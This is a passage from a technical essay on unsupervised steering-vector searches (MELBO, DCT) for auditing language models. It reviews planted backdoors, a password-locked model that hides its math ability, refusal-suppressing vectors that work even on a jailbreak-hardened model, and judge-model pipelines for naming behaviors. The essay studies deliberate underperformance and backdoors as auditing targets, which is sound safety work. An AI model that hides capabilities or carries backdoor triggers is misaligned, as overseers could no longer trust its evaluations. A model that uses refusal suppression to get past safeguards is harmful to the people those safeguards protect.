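Random vectors are also fairly easy to beat. A tougher comparison is with the directions that have the largest effect when the added vector is very short, which a researcher can compute without a long optimization. In a comment, Mack reports trying the first few of these on the bomb prompt with Qwen-1.8B. They did nothing interesting at any vector length, and he concluded that the full optimization was necessary. However, Power Steering uses nearly the same directions, and Ayyub and Strand later steered Qwen3-14B strongly with them. Mack's conclusion may hold only for very small models, or he may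 have looked at too few directions.

### A hidden mathematical ability

Researchers can also plant a behavior by hiding an ability the model already has. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, an open math model. When the prompt contains the password, the model gets 65% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Without the password, it imitates a much weaker model and gets 3%.

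Mack fitted an exponential DCT to eight MATH questions, which gave him 512 vectors. He tried them on 32 more questions, kept the best vector and tested it on another 100. It raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the 62 percentage points the lock had taken away.

Mack didn't use the last 100 questions to choose the vector, so picking the best of 512 doesn't inflate the 23%. But he needed the correct answers to pick it, so only the search was unsupervised. He also reports on one vector, so the result doesn't give a yield. In his comments, he writes that the method is good at finding "a bunch of vectors" for the most salient concept in a set of prompts, such as higher capability on password-locked models. Presumably several of the 512 helped, but he doesn't say how many.

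A reader would also have trouble spotting this behavior. One correct answer could be luck, whereas one reply about cheese is enough to show that something odd is happening. The steered model still gets 77% of the questions wrong, so someone skimming a few replies would probably put the vector among the noisy ones. "Better at mathematics" is a good description, but it takes many scored answers to see that it applies.

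### Later tests

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried MELBO on backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and newer model than Qwen-1.8B. They trained the simplest version to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt related to fruit. It gave this reply to 91% of fruit-related prompts and 1% of other prompts.

MELBO sometimes brought out planted responses, but the vectors didn't work consistently across prompts and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They give no count, and they dropped the unsupervised approach after it failed on this simplest model. The failure didn't surprise them, because a large change in activations isn't necessarily a sign of a backdoor.

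This result looks worse than Mack's, but Qin and colleagues also required more: their vectors had to work on many ordinary prompts and reveal the trigger as well as the response. Mack doesn't report testing his eight backdoor vectors on other prompts, so some of them might not have met the same requirements.

Qin and colleagues did better when they gave the search a target reply, recovering the triggers of all three of their toy backdoors. Hua planted one of these backdoors, and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the response, a kind of blind test that Mack's experiment lacked.

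Even the supervised search failed in more realistic settings. In one, the team fine-tuned the model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but when the researchers compared these vectors with a catalog of labeled features from inside the model, the closest matches had nothing to do with peanuts. A vector's effect can therefore be easy to name even when nobody can interpret its direction. The researchers also caution that fixed responses like the banana warning may be unusually easy to work backward from, which could also be true of Mack's cheese example.

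Other recent tests use planted behaviors to evaluate different methods, and most measure detection. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports a monitor that flagged 44% to 100% of completions with a trigger across 13 models, with false alarms on under 1.2% of benign data. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) evaluates detectors on 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each backdoor, including a password lock. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai look for hidden behaviors without knowing the trigger or the response, but they use fine-tuning. These methods may well be more useful to an auditor than MELBO, but a detection score doesn't measure the yield of nameable vectors, since a detector could flag every triggered prompt without producing one.

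### Yield and coverage

Auditors want a high yield so that they waste less time reading, but they also want high coverage, the share of the model's behaviors that the search finds, so that they don't miss dangerous ones.

The share of vectors that yield a nameable behavior can be a poor guide to how many behaviors the search found. In Mack's backdoor experiment on the Chat model, only 3% of the vectors produced a planted response, but the search found both of the responses he had planted. Conversely, if a DCT fitted to harmful requests returned 512 vectors that all suppressed refusals, every vector would yield a nameable behavior, but the search would have found only one.

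Coverage does depend on how often the search hits each particular behavior. If each vector independently has a chance *r* of producing it, the chance that all *n* vectors miss it is

$$(1-r)^n$$

One Chat vector in 100 produced the cheese response, so suppose *r* is 1%. A search with 32 vectors, like the one on the bomb prompt, would miss the response 72% of the time. A search with 100 vectors would miss it 37% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 300 vectors. Mack was therefore somewhat lucky to find both responses in the Chat model, although making the vectors orthogonal may have improved his chances by preventing some repeats.

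For the swap backdoor, *r* may be close to zero, in which case training more vectors hardly helps. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* notes more generally that MELBO might find behaviors nobody would have thought to look for, but isn't guaranteed to find any specific one.

A test with planted behaviors can measure coverage only of those behaviors. If we include the swap, Mack's searches on Qwen-1.8B found two of three behaviors, the two least like the model's normal output.

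## How many vectors share one behavior

We need to know how often vectors produce the same behavior to convert a count of nameable vectors into a count of behaviors. The evidence comes from a search designed to find such duplicates and from an ordinary search that returned many of them.

### More than 800 vectors that write code

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner worked with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. MELBO had given them a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python, even when the question had nothing to do with programming. They then looked for other vectors with the same effect:

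1. Add the original vector at layer 8 while the model reads a prompt such as "How to make a bomb?", and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens.
2. Start a new vector at layer 8 and adjust it by gradient descent, so that the averaged activations at layer 16 come as close as possible to the recorded ones.
3. After each adjustment, remove any part of the new vector that overlaps with the original or with a vector already found.
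4. Keep the result and start again.

Mack used the same constraint in the hope of finding new behaviors, whereas here the goal is to reproduce an old one.

The procedure produced 1,558 vectors before the new ones shrank to nothing. Most of the vectors up to the high 800s made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in others such as JavaScript. After that, the effect became less reliable. Vector 894, for example, produced a refusal followed by pseudocode. From about vector 1,032, most replies either refused or complied in ordinary prose, and from about 1,300, most were refusals.

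Goldman-Wetzler and Turner checked for code mainly by reading the replies to the bomb question. They report that the effect carries over to other types of prompt, but give no figures. Their standard for code was also loose. One reply had a class name partly in Chinese, and the JavaScript example contains syntax errors, so "writes text that looks like code" would be a more accurate name for the behavior.

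They also computed the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's predictions under each new vector and under the original. It stayed near zero until about vector 700, then swung between low and high values, and finally stayed high. They computed it only at the last token of the prompt, so it compares only predictions for the first token of the reply. Two vectors that both make the model open with the word "class" can have a low divergence even if the rest of their replies differ.

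The measure can also miss vectors that repeat a behavior. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner applied the procedure to three more MELBO vectors: one made the model answer as an alien species, one made it write a science or math problem, and one made it stop refusing. Few of the resulting alien and science vectors had a divergence near zero. But after reading more of the outputs, they concluded that about 800 of each seemed to work.

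MELBO fixes the length of its vectors, but this procedure didn't, and the length rose from 7 to about 20. When the researchers shortened some of the new code vectors to 7, the model went back to refusing, so an ordinary search with R set to 7 would not have returned those vectors as code vectors. More importantly, the procedure was designed to produce repeats. The figure of 800 indicates how many near-duplicates can exist in this model, not how often an unsupervised search returns one.

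### 240 vectors from one search

In an ordinary search, Mack fitted an exponential DCT to eight harmful requests on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and scored the 512 resulting vectors on his "Sure" versus "Sorry" scale. 240 of them (47%) scored above 5, a threshold he calls arbitrary. He reports that each of the 240 appeared to suppress refusal, with slight variations, as if he were sampling repeatedly from one model that never refuses. Even with the lowest-ranked of these vectors, the model complied with the requests he shows.

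The prompts probably explain much of this repetition. All eight offered the model the same choice between refusing and complying, so suppressing refusal was an obvious way to cause a large change. A more varied set of prompts might produce fewer vectors with the same behavior.

The 240 vectors weren't orthogonal. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. Over all pairs of the 240, the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.19. For random vectors in this model's 4,096 dimensions, the average would be about 0.01.

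These two figures are enough to calculate how widely the vectors spread. The participation ratio is a standard measure of spread that equals *m* for *m* orthogonal vectors and 1 for *m* identical ones. For the 240 vectors it is

$$\frac{m^2}{\sum_{i,j}\cos^2(v_i, v_j)} = \frac{240^2}{240 + 240 \times 239 \times (0.36^2 + 0.19^2)} \approx 6$$

By this measure, the 240 vectors cover about as much space as six orthogonal ones. The same calculation for 800 code vectors gives 800, because they are exactly orthogonal. Both sets repeat roughly one behavior, so the spread of the vectors is a poor guide to the number of behaviors.

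Mack also tested whether combining the 240 vectors would give a better one. He averaged them, rescaled the result to the usual length and tested it on new requests. It scored 9.80, which was better than the typical individual vector (7.85) but worse than the best one (14.19). The leading direction from a singular value decomposition of the vectors scored 10.31.

### Noisy copies of one direction

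Perhaps the model has one true direction for each behavior, and every vector that produces the behavior contains some of that direction plus a large irrelevant component. The irrelevant components could differ enough to make the vectors orthogonal.

Geometry tightly limits this explanation for the code vectors. If vectors are mutually orthogonal, the squares of their cosines with any single direction add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors overlap equally with a true code direction, each cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. One commenter on the post suggested an overlap of about 0.3, but another pointed out that only a handful of vectors could overlap that much with the same direction. The maximum is 11 if the vectors are exactly orthogonal.

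An overlap of 0.035 is barely more than chance. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically overlaps with any given direction by about 0.022, and about one in 18 would overlap with the code direction by 0.035 or more. If only the component along the code direction mattered, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should make the model write code. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner don't report testing random vectors this way, but such a high rate would be surprising.

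The averaging results are also hard to explain if the code vectors are noisy copies of a single vector. Averaging noisy copies keeps their shared component the same size and partly cancels the noise, so the average should work at least as well as one copy. But the average of the first 20 code vectors produced a plain refusal. The average of the first three made the model comply without writing code, and the average of the first two gave refusals, code or a mixture.

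A commenter suggested that the averages were too short. The average of *n* orthogonal vectors of length *a* has length $a/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging 20 vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length about 4.5, and even the individual code vectors failed at length 7. When the researchers multiplied the averages by $\sqrt{n}$ to restore their length, the model wrote code again.

The results make more sense if a region of directions leads to code and a vector anywhere in that region has to be long enough to work. Some readers took them as support for a single code direction, but the short average contained as much of that direction as a typical individual vector and still failed.

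The other behaviors didn't combine as well. Rescaled averages of the alien vectors kept the tone but produced fewer mentions of bombs. With rescaled averages of the science vectors, the model sometimes stopped refusing instead of writing a problem, and with those of the refusal-suppressing vectors, it sometimes told stories. This suggests that the vectors within each set aren't fully interchangeable.

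The noisy-copy explanation fits Mack's 240 vectors better, since they overlap much more. If each vector had a cosine of 0.6 with one true direction and were otherwise random, the cosine between two of them would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which matches his average. But the standard deviation across pairs would then be only about 0.01, and he found 0.19. Either some vectors contain much more of the true direction than others, or they form clusters that share something else.

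The scores are also a problem. The average of 240 such copies would point almost exactly along the true direction, so it should score about as high as any vector could. Yet the best individual vector beat it by more than four points. Picking the highest of 240 scores inflates the best vector's result somewhat, but the gap is more than twice the gain from averaging.

Mack also noted that the 240 vectors don't collapse onto a smaller number of dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because noisy copies would also spread over 240 dimensions due to their random parts.

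### Many inputs, one effect

The layers between source and target are nonlinear, so they can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly identical outputs. A commenter tested this on the code vectors with the question "How do I feed the cat?" Steering with different code vectors produced layer 16 activations that pointed in very similar directions, while steering with random vectors did not. The activations were less similar for the last vectors in the series, which also produced code less reliably.

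Goldman-Wetzler and Turner trained the vectors to match at layer 16, so convergence on the training prompt would have shown little. The cat question is better evidence because the training didn't involve it.

Mack found a similar pattern in two vectors that he hadn't trained to match, vectors 9 and 22 from the bomb prompt on Qwen-14B-Chat, which were orthogonal and both suppressed refusal. The changes they caused at the target layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52 over all tokens and 0.87 at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. He saw hints of the same pattern while designing the DCT. Forcing the output directions to be orthogonal made the fit less stable, and he suspected that many directions at the source layer write to a smaller number of directions at the target layer.

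Convergence explains how orthogonal vectors can produce one behavior, but not why the model has so many suitable inputs. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest that a model may need several directions for a concept it often combines with others. If so, common behaviors should have more vectors than rare ones. Their results seemed to show this when they relied on the KL divergence, but their later estimate of about 800 alien vectors contradicts it, because answering as an alien species is surely much rarer than writing code.

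They also considered whether the repeats were adversarial, meaning that the optimizer had found artificial inputs unlike any in ordinary use. The vectors' large lengths fit this idea. Against it, they argued that the vectors work across prompts and that artifacts should be about equally numerous for every behavior, though the later estimate also weakens the second argument. They propose testing the idea directly by letting the unsteered model write a lot of code and checking whether any of the 800 directions appear strongly in its residual stream.

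Another commenter proposed that each vector represents a different token common in code, and that the model writes code to lead up to that token. The replies give little support for this, because most of the printed examples begin with "class" and the low KL divergences show that hundreds of the vectors led to nearly the same first-token predictions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason to expect repeats. For short vectors, the network's response is approximately linear, so we can write the change in its output as $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix of first derivatives. If the later layers ignore some direction $v_0$, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

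$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

A researcher can therefore add any amount of $v_0$ to a steering vector without changing the output. This would help explain why the 800 code vectors can contain so much unrelated material without ruining the text. In support of this, a commenter reported that in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, uniformly random directions had much less effect than random directions chosen to resemble the model's real activations.

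The paper's experiments only partly support the argument. They used two methods to extract vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet automatic classifiers gave similar scores to the texts generated with each vector, with averages differing by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. But texts generated with two vectors that barely affect a trait would also get similar scores, so a small difference doesn't by itself show that both vectors work.

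The main test added a random orthogonal vector to the original one, which was still fully present, so it isn't surprising that the trait scores changed little. The code vectors are much stronger evidence because they contain none of the original. The added vectors still affected the later layers. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, an orthogonal addition changed the next-token scores about as much as the steering vector itself had. For formality, the distances were 41 and 44. The trait stayed roughly the same while the wording presumably changed, so two such vectors count as near-duplicates, though their outputs aren't necessarily identical.

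### One primary direction and many secondary ones

Mack also tried removing each of his 240 vectors' directions from the model's activations, one at a time, instead of adding them. He scored the replies on the same scale as before. Removing one direction usually failed to suppress refusal; the average score was −2.39 and the best was 5.94. Removing the average of all 240 vectors scored 7.30, higher than removing any single one.

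He hypothesizes that the model normally relies on one primary direction to recognize harmful requests. Many secondary directions can also suppress refusal when someone adds them, but removing any one of them has little effect because the model doesn't depend on it.

Noisy copies of a single direction would produce the same pattern. If a vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the true direction, removing it removes only about a third of that direction (0.6² = 0.36), while removing the average removes nearly all of it. The main evidence for useful secondary directions is therefore that the best added vector beat the average.

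Other evidence also favors a region over a single line. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions generally affected refusal. Five is far below 240, but the test was stricter because mixtures of the directions also had to affect refusal.

On balance, convergence at later layers is the best explanation for the code vectors. The 240 refusal vectors probably share a direction in part, but the spread of their cosines and the success of the best one suggest that a shared direction doesn't fully explain their common behavior. Mack leaves open whether they differ in describable ways. If they do, some may deserve separate names.

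### Grouping vectors by their effects

Two steering vectors can be orthogonal and still produce the same behavior. Orthogonality doesn't even guarantee that the network handles them separately. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual one, and removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They then defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. They trained several directions to meet this condition, and all of them still affected refusal, so even directions that work separately inside the model can share a name.

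A count of behaviors should group the vectors by what they do. The usual grouping methods need a measure of similarity, and at least four measures could serve.

| What to compare | What it may wrongly merge | What it may wrongly split |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors, by cosine | Similar directions that lead to different replies | The 800 code vectors |
| Changes at the target layer, by cosine | Behaviors that share a large common change, such as dropping a refusal | One behavior whose traces differ at unimportant tokens |
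| Embeddings of the steered replies | Different behaviors on the same topic | One behavior in different languages or on different topics |
| Written descriptions | Different behaviors with equally vague descriptions | One behavior described in different words or detail |

Comparing the vectors themselves takes almost no computing, but it fails on the code vectors because the cosine between every pair is zero, so any sensible cutoff would put each vector in its own group. A DCT's vectors can overlap, and close neighbors may well be repeats, but distant vectors may be too.

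Changes at the target layer are more informative. A researcher can also measure them before the model writes anything, which makes it practical to sort thousands of vectors. But the grouping depends on which tokens the researcher compares. With a cosine cutoff of 0.7, vectors 9 and 22 would form one group when compared at the end of the prompt (0.87) but two groups when compared over all tokens (0.52). The cutoff also has to allow for high background similarity, because the average cosine over all pairs of Mack's bomb-prompt vectors was 0.25.

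An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings of the replies come closer to what a reader sees, but they can reflect the prompt's subject more than the vector's effect. If every prompt is about bombs, a refusal and an answer may have similar embeddings because both discuss bombs. Comparing each reply with the unsteered reply to the same prompt, over many prompts, would reduce this problem.

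Small but important changes are harder to catch with embeddings. Mack's planted arithmetic error changed an 11 to a 30 in otherwise normal working, which might barely change the embedding. Embeddings could also easily separate the Python vectors from the JavaScript ones, although "writes code" describes both.

The most direct way to count nameable behaviors is to use written descriptions, but the count then depends on how they are worded. "Role-plays" would cover both the Minecraft vector and the Dungeons and Dragons vector, while "talks about Minecraft" would cover only the first.

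It makes sense to use the measures in stages, first grouping the vectors by the changes they cause at the target layer, then running members of each group on the same held-out prompts and describing the replies. A blind matching test, like the one for Mack's hybrid vectors, would then show whether two groups produce different behaviors. If a reader matches the replies to the two descriptions no better than chance, the groups should count as one behavior.

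Even then, some sets have no natural boundaries. In the code series, the replies change gradually from Python to code mixed with refusals, then to plain refusals. A method that joins each vector to its nearest neighbor could link the whole series into one group, even though its ends have nothing in common. Comparing each vector with the center of its group avoids such chains, but someone still has to decide how far from the center a vector may be.

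Researchers could also try to prevent repeats during the search. After seeing how similar the target-layer changes were, Mack suggested penalizing that similarity instead of requiring the steering vectors to be orthogonal. A commenter suggested training all the vectors together so that their effects at the target layer are as far apart as possible, but warned that the search could meet this goal by finding many different kinds of gibberish.

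### The effective number of behaviors

The number of groups doesn't show how unevenly the search found them. Suppose that of 100 nameable vectors, 80 suppress refusal, 10 make the model talk about Minecraft and 10 make it answer in German. Reporting three groups would leave out that most of the vectors produce the same behavior.

The effective number of behaviors takes this into account. If a share $p_k$ of the nameable vectors produces behavior *k*, and there are *K* behaviors, then

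$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is larger when the vectors are spread more evenly across behaviors. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of behaviors. If the three behaviors had equal shares, the effective number would be exactly 3. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639 and the effective number is about 1.9, so the search is about as varied as one that found two behaviors equally often.

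The unevenness matters to an auditor who can't read all 100 vectors. An auditor who reads ten at random has a 33% chance of seeing none of the Minecraft vectors, and the same chance of seeing none of the German ones. Grouping the vectors first would let the auditor read one or two from each group.

The effective number depends heavily on how finely we divide the behaviors. Suppose we read more closely and split the 80 refusal-suppressing vectors into four equal groups, one each for role-play, lectures, lists and added warnings. There are now six behaviors, and the effective number rises from 1.9 to 5.7, although the vectors are the same.

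The effective number also gives little weight to rare behaviors, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to find. If only one vector out of 100 revealed a backdoor, that vector would hardly change the effective number. It is therefore best to report the number of groups and their sizes as well.

For Mack's four interesting vectors from the bomb prompt, the effective number is 4 if each has its own behavior and 2.8 if vectors 9 and 22 share one. In his DCT on harmful requests, 240 of the 512 vectors suppressed refusal, and he doesn't say what the other 272 did. If the 240 count as one behavior, the effective number for all 512 is at most about 39, which would require each of the other 272 to have a nameable behavior of its own.

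## Filtering and naming large sets with judge models

A DCT can return 512 vectors in half a minute. Running each of them on 20 prompts gives 10,240 replies, far more than most people would read. Researchers therefore pass the replies to a judge model, a second language model that scores or describes them. A judge can process every reply, but even a fairly accurate one produces many false alarms when most of the vectors yield no nameable behavior.

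### Removing weak effects and broken text

The check that takes the least effort is to drop vectors that barely change the output. The size of the change at the target layer can't identify these vectors, because the search has already maximized it. The researcher has to compare steered and unsteered text, which should differ more than two unsteered replies to the same prompt do.

This check wrongly discards vectors with rare effects. If a vector completely changes the replies to 2 of 50 prompts, its average change is only 4% of what it would be if it changed all 50, so it would probably fall below the cutoff. A backdoor might behave this way. Using the largest change on any prompt would keep the vector, but it would also keep more vectors whose large change was due to chance. The check also wrongly keeps many vectors that only reword replies. Each word depends on the earlier ones, so one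 different word near the start can change the rest of the reply without changing the model's behavior.

The next step is to drop broken text. One automatic measure is how improbable the text is under the unsteered model. This can wrongly flag fluent text that is merely unexpected, such as an answer about Minecraft to a question about bombs. It can also miss a phrase that repeats endlessly, because the phrase becomes highly probable after a few repetitions.

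A judge model can do better. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B labeled steered replies as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of a sample. But a single label is awkward for a reply that fits two categories, such as the ARENA participants' ungrammatical German sentence about a dog's legs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by calling the judge twice, once to score the concept and once to score text quality.

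The researcher then has to combine the concept and fluency scores. Suppose a reply gets full marks for the concept and zero for fluency. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) averages the two scores, each out of 100, so this reply would get 50, the same as one that scored 50 on both. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) multiplies them, so the reply would get zero.

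Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, used three scores, each 0, 1 or 2. They measure how well the reply expresses the concept (*c*), how relevant it is to the instruction (*r*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{r} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. Wu and colleagues also chose the size of each vector on five instructions and scored it on five others, so that a lucky choice of size wouldn't inflate the result.

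The relevance score suits the goal of controlling a model without spoiling its answers, but it would distort a count of nameable behaviors. One of the ARENA helpline vectors made the model answer a request for a joke with emotional support. A judge would presumably give that reply 2 for concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so the overall score would be zero even though the behavior is easy to name.

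A fluency cutoff also has to suit the model. Chalnev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the coherence of text from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model trained only to continue text. The unsteered text scored 0.64 out of 1, so a cutoff of 0.7 would have rejected the model's ordinary writing.

### From consistent change to tested description

The remaining vectors are tested on held-out prompts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) measured consistency without requiring a description. For each prompt, they subtracted the embedding of the unsteered reply from the embedding of the steered one, then computed how similar these differences were across prompts. A high similarity means the vector shifts replies in roughly the same direction regardless of the prompt.

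Filtering for consistent effects across prompts can wrongly keep a vector that breaks the text in the same way every time, if the fluency check missed it. It can also discard behaviors that appear only on certain prompts. A refusal-suppressing vector may do very little to a request for a pie recipe, so its effect would look weak or inconsistent on a set of everyday instructions. Using several kinds of prompt and scoring each kind separately is safer.

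Next, a judge model compares steered with unsteered replies and describes the change. The main danger is that a judge asked what changed will nearly always report a difference, so the instructions should allow the answer "no consistent change". The judge can also miss behaviors that are visible only in aggregate results, such as the improved accuracy of Mack's password-locked model.

To test the description, the researcher gives it to a second judge, which has to pick out the steered output. If the choice is between a steered and an unsteered reply, the judge can succeed by ignoring the description and picking the odder reply. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem for vectors that run between two opposite concepts. The judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, sees two outputs but none of the steering settings. It is asked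 about one of the two concepts, chosen at random, so recognizing the steered output is not enough to answer correctly.

An unsupervised vector has no named opposite, but the researcher can use descriptions of other vectors as wrong answers. *Line of Sight* (2025) used a similar format to check a judge's scores on an image-and-text model. People read a steered response and chose the closest match from four image classes: the target, the original and two distractors. For unsupervised vectors, the second judge could read a steered reply and choose among four descriptions, one of them written for that vector.

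With four options and 20 replies, a judge that guesses will get five right on average. If the researcher requires at least nine correct answers, a guessing judge passes about 4% of the time, so among 461 vectors with no nameable behavior, about 19 would pass by luck. Requiring 12 would reduce this to less than one. But if a good description identified the right reply 60% of the time, a cutoff of 12 would wrongly discard it 40% of the time, compared with 6% for a cutoff of nine.

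Near-duplicates also cause wrongful rejections. If two of the four descriptions are "answers in Python" and "writes code", the judge may choose the wrong one even though both are accurate. To avoid this, the researcher can first group the vectors by their effects, then draw the wrong answers from other groups.

### Twenty adapters and five vectors

The 20-adapter study reported five interpretable vectors on Qwen1.5-14B. It used a judge model to describe the changes but didn't test whether the descriptions could identify steered outputs.

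The researcher did 20 training runs. In each, they added a small adapter to each of the model's 48 layers and trained the adapters to make the output probabilities differ from the original model's. Rewarding difference alone made the model spread its probability over too many tokens and write gibberish, so the researcher also rewarded confidence in the tokens the model sampled. Training took one pass through 384 prompts, with themes such as "Drunk Friends at 3 AM" meant to draw out something other than the usual assistant manner.

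An adapter's effect can depend on the input, while a steering vector is the same for every input. To turn each set of adapters into vectors, the researcher averaged the difference between the adapted and original models' activations at each layer. They then measured how much of the behavior survived this conversion:

1. Run the adapted model on 96 prompts that the training hadn't used.
2. Give its replies and the original model's to Gemini 2.5 Flash in six random batches, which yields six descriptions such as "more assertive" or "avoids pleasantries".
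3. Repeat both steps with the extracted vectors in place of the adapters.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each adapter description and each vector description.
5. Pair the descriptions one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.

If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the embeddings of the two sets of descriptions, and the total is divided by the number of pairs, the score is

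$$S = \frac{1}{6}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{6} \cos\big(a_i,\, b_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where π ranges over the 720 possible pairings. The 20 scores ran from about 0.71 to 0.86, and the researcher reported the top five as linear, interpretable vectors, a yield of 25%.

But this score measures whether the adapters and the vector get similar descriptions, not whether either has a nameable behavior. One set of adapters made the model brash and rude in almost every reply, which was their most obvious behavior and an easy one to name. Their vector didn't make the model rude, but it still scored 0.80, which is in the upper half of the range.

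It is also unclear what score two unrelated sets of descriptions would get. All the descriptions are about a chatbot's manner, so their embeddings are probably fairly similar anyway, and choosing the best of 720 pairings raises the score. The researcher could have measured this baseline by comparing each adapter's descriptions with those of a vector from a different run. If unrelated sets scored 0.70, scores in most of the range from 0.71 to 0.86 would be hard to distinguish from no match.

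Only three of the top five vectors steered cleanly, making the model ask follow-up questions, preach or express empathy. Whether these count as behaviors depends partly on whether a change of manner does. Gemini described the fourth vector as adding a third character to the conversation, but its clearest effect came from subtracting it, which reliably produced alliterative, poetic text. A pipeline that only adds vectors would have missed this effect. The researcher suspects that the vector combines two directions.

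The fifth made the model present itself as an AI more often than usual, but the researcher acknowledges it didn't generalize well. The test may have been too easy overall, because the 96 prompts shared scenarios with the training prompts and the researcher had included them when extracting the vectors.

The yield is 15% if only the three clean vectors count (Wilson interval 5% to 36%) and 25% if five of the 20 count (11% to 47%). But the researcher writes that the adapters generally settled into easily recognizable behaviors. The share of adapters with a nameable behavior could therefore be well above 25%, and the conversion to vectors may have lost many of those behaviors.

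### Ranking by a behavior chosen in advance

Mack used no descriptions when he ranked DCT vectors by how strongly they favored "Sure" over "Sorry". This is much faster than using a judge, since the model doesn't have to write a reply. It also works well for its purpose. He reports a 62% success rate on the version of Mistral-7B hardened against jailbreaks.

Researchers can only use the ranking to find a behavior they have already named, though. A vector that makes the model answer in German or talk about music could rank anywhere. Mack was unsure how well the measure tracks even refusals. The scores seemed to drop slightly when he used more than 12 training prompts, and he couldn't tell whether the vectors had become worse or the measure was inaccurate.

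### How many passes are false

Suppose a search returns 512 vectors and 10% of them, about 51, have a nameable behavior. If a judge model passes 90% of these and wrongly passes 10% of the rest, it passes about 46 of the 51 nameable vectors and about 46 of the other 461, so about half of the vectors that pass have no nameable behavior.

In general, if a share π of the vectors is nameable, and the judge passes a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the others, the false share of the passes is

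$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

The share of passes that are false rises as nameable vectors get rarer. If only 3% of the 512 were nameable, the same judge would pass 14 nameable vectors and 50 others, so 78% of the passes would be false. Reducing *f* lowers this share greatly. With 10% nameable and *f* at 2%, only nine passes would be false, or 17% of the total.

A second test can also help, but only if it makes different mistakes. A second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would cut the 46 false passes to about five, but would also remove about five real ones. If it read the same replies with the same instructions, it would probably repeat many of the first judge's errors. Testing the description on new replies makes such repeats less likely.

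A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the count. If the judge passes a share *q* of all the vectors, the estimated share of nameable ones is

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, *q* is 92/512, or 18%, so the estimate is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 10%, which is correct. The raw 18% is nearly twice the true yield.

### Random vectors and shuffled descriptions

To estimate *f*, the researcher can run random vectors through the whole pipeline along with the learned ones. Random vectors rarely produce a nameable behavior, so nearly all of those that pass are false positives.

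The test needs many random vectors. If 10 of 100 pass, the Wilson interval for *f* runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With *q* at 18% and *s* at 90%, the estimated yield could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. If 100 of 1,000 random vectors pass, the range for the yield narrows to 8% to 12%.

Most random vectors at the usual length barely change the text, so they are a weak test of how the judge handles vectors with a strong but incoherent effect. Lengthening some of them until they change the text as much as the learned vectors do would give a harder test.

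To test the second judge, the researcher shuffles the descriptions, pairing one vector's description with another vector's replies, and asks the judge whether they match. If the judge often labels these pairs as matches, either it is too lenient or the descriptions are too vague. For example, "more engaging and conversational" might seem to fit half the vectors in a set. Some matches will be correct because the two vectors are near-duplicates, so a person should check a sample of the matches.

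Hiramatsu and colleagues ran one of the few published pipelines with a control of this kind, though their vectors came from labeled data. They recorded activations on two contrasting sets of text, such as safe and unsafe replies, and subtracted each activation in one set from its closest match in the other. They then trained a small network to express these differences as combinations of 16 directions. They repeated this across two datasets, two models and two layers, which gave 128 candidate directions.

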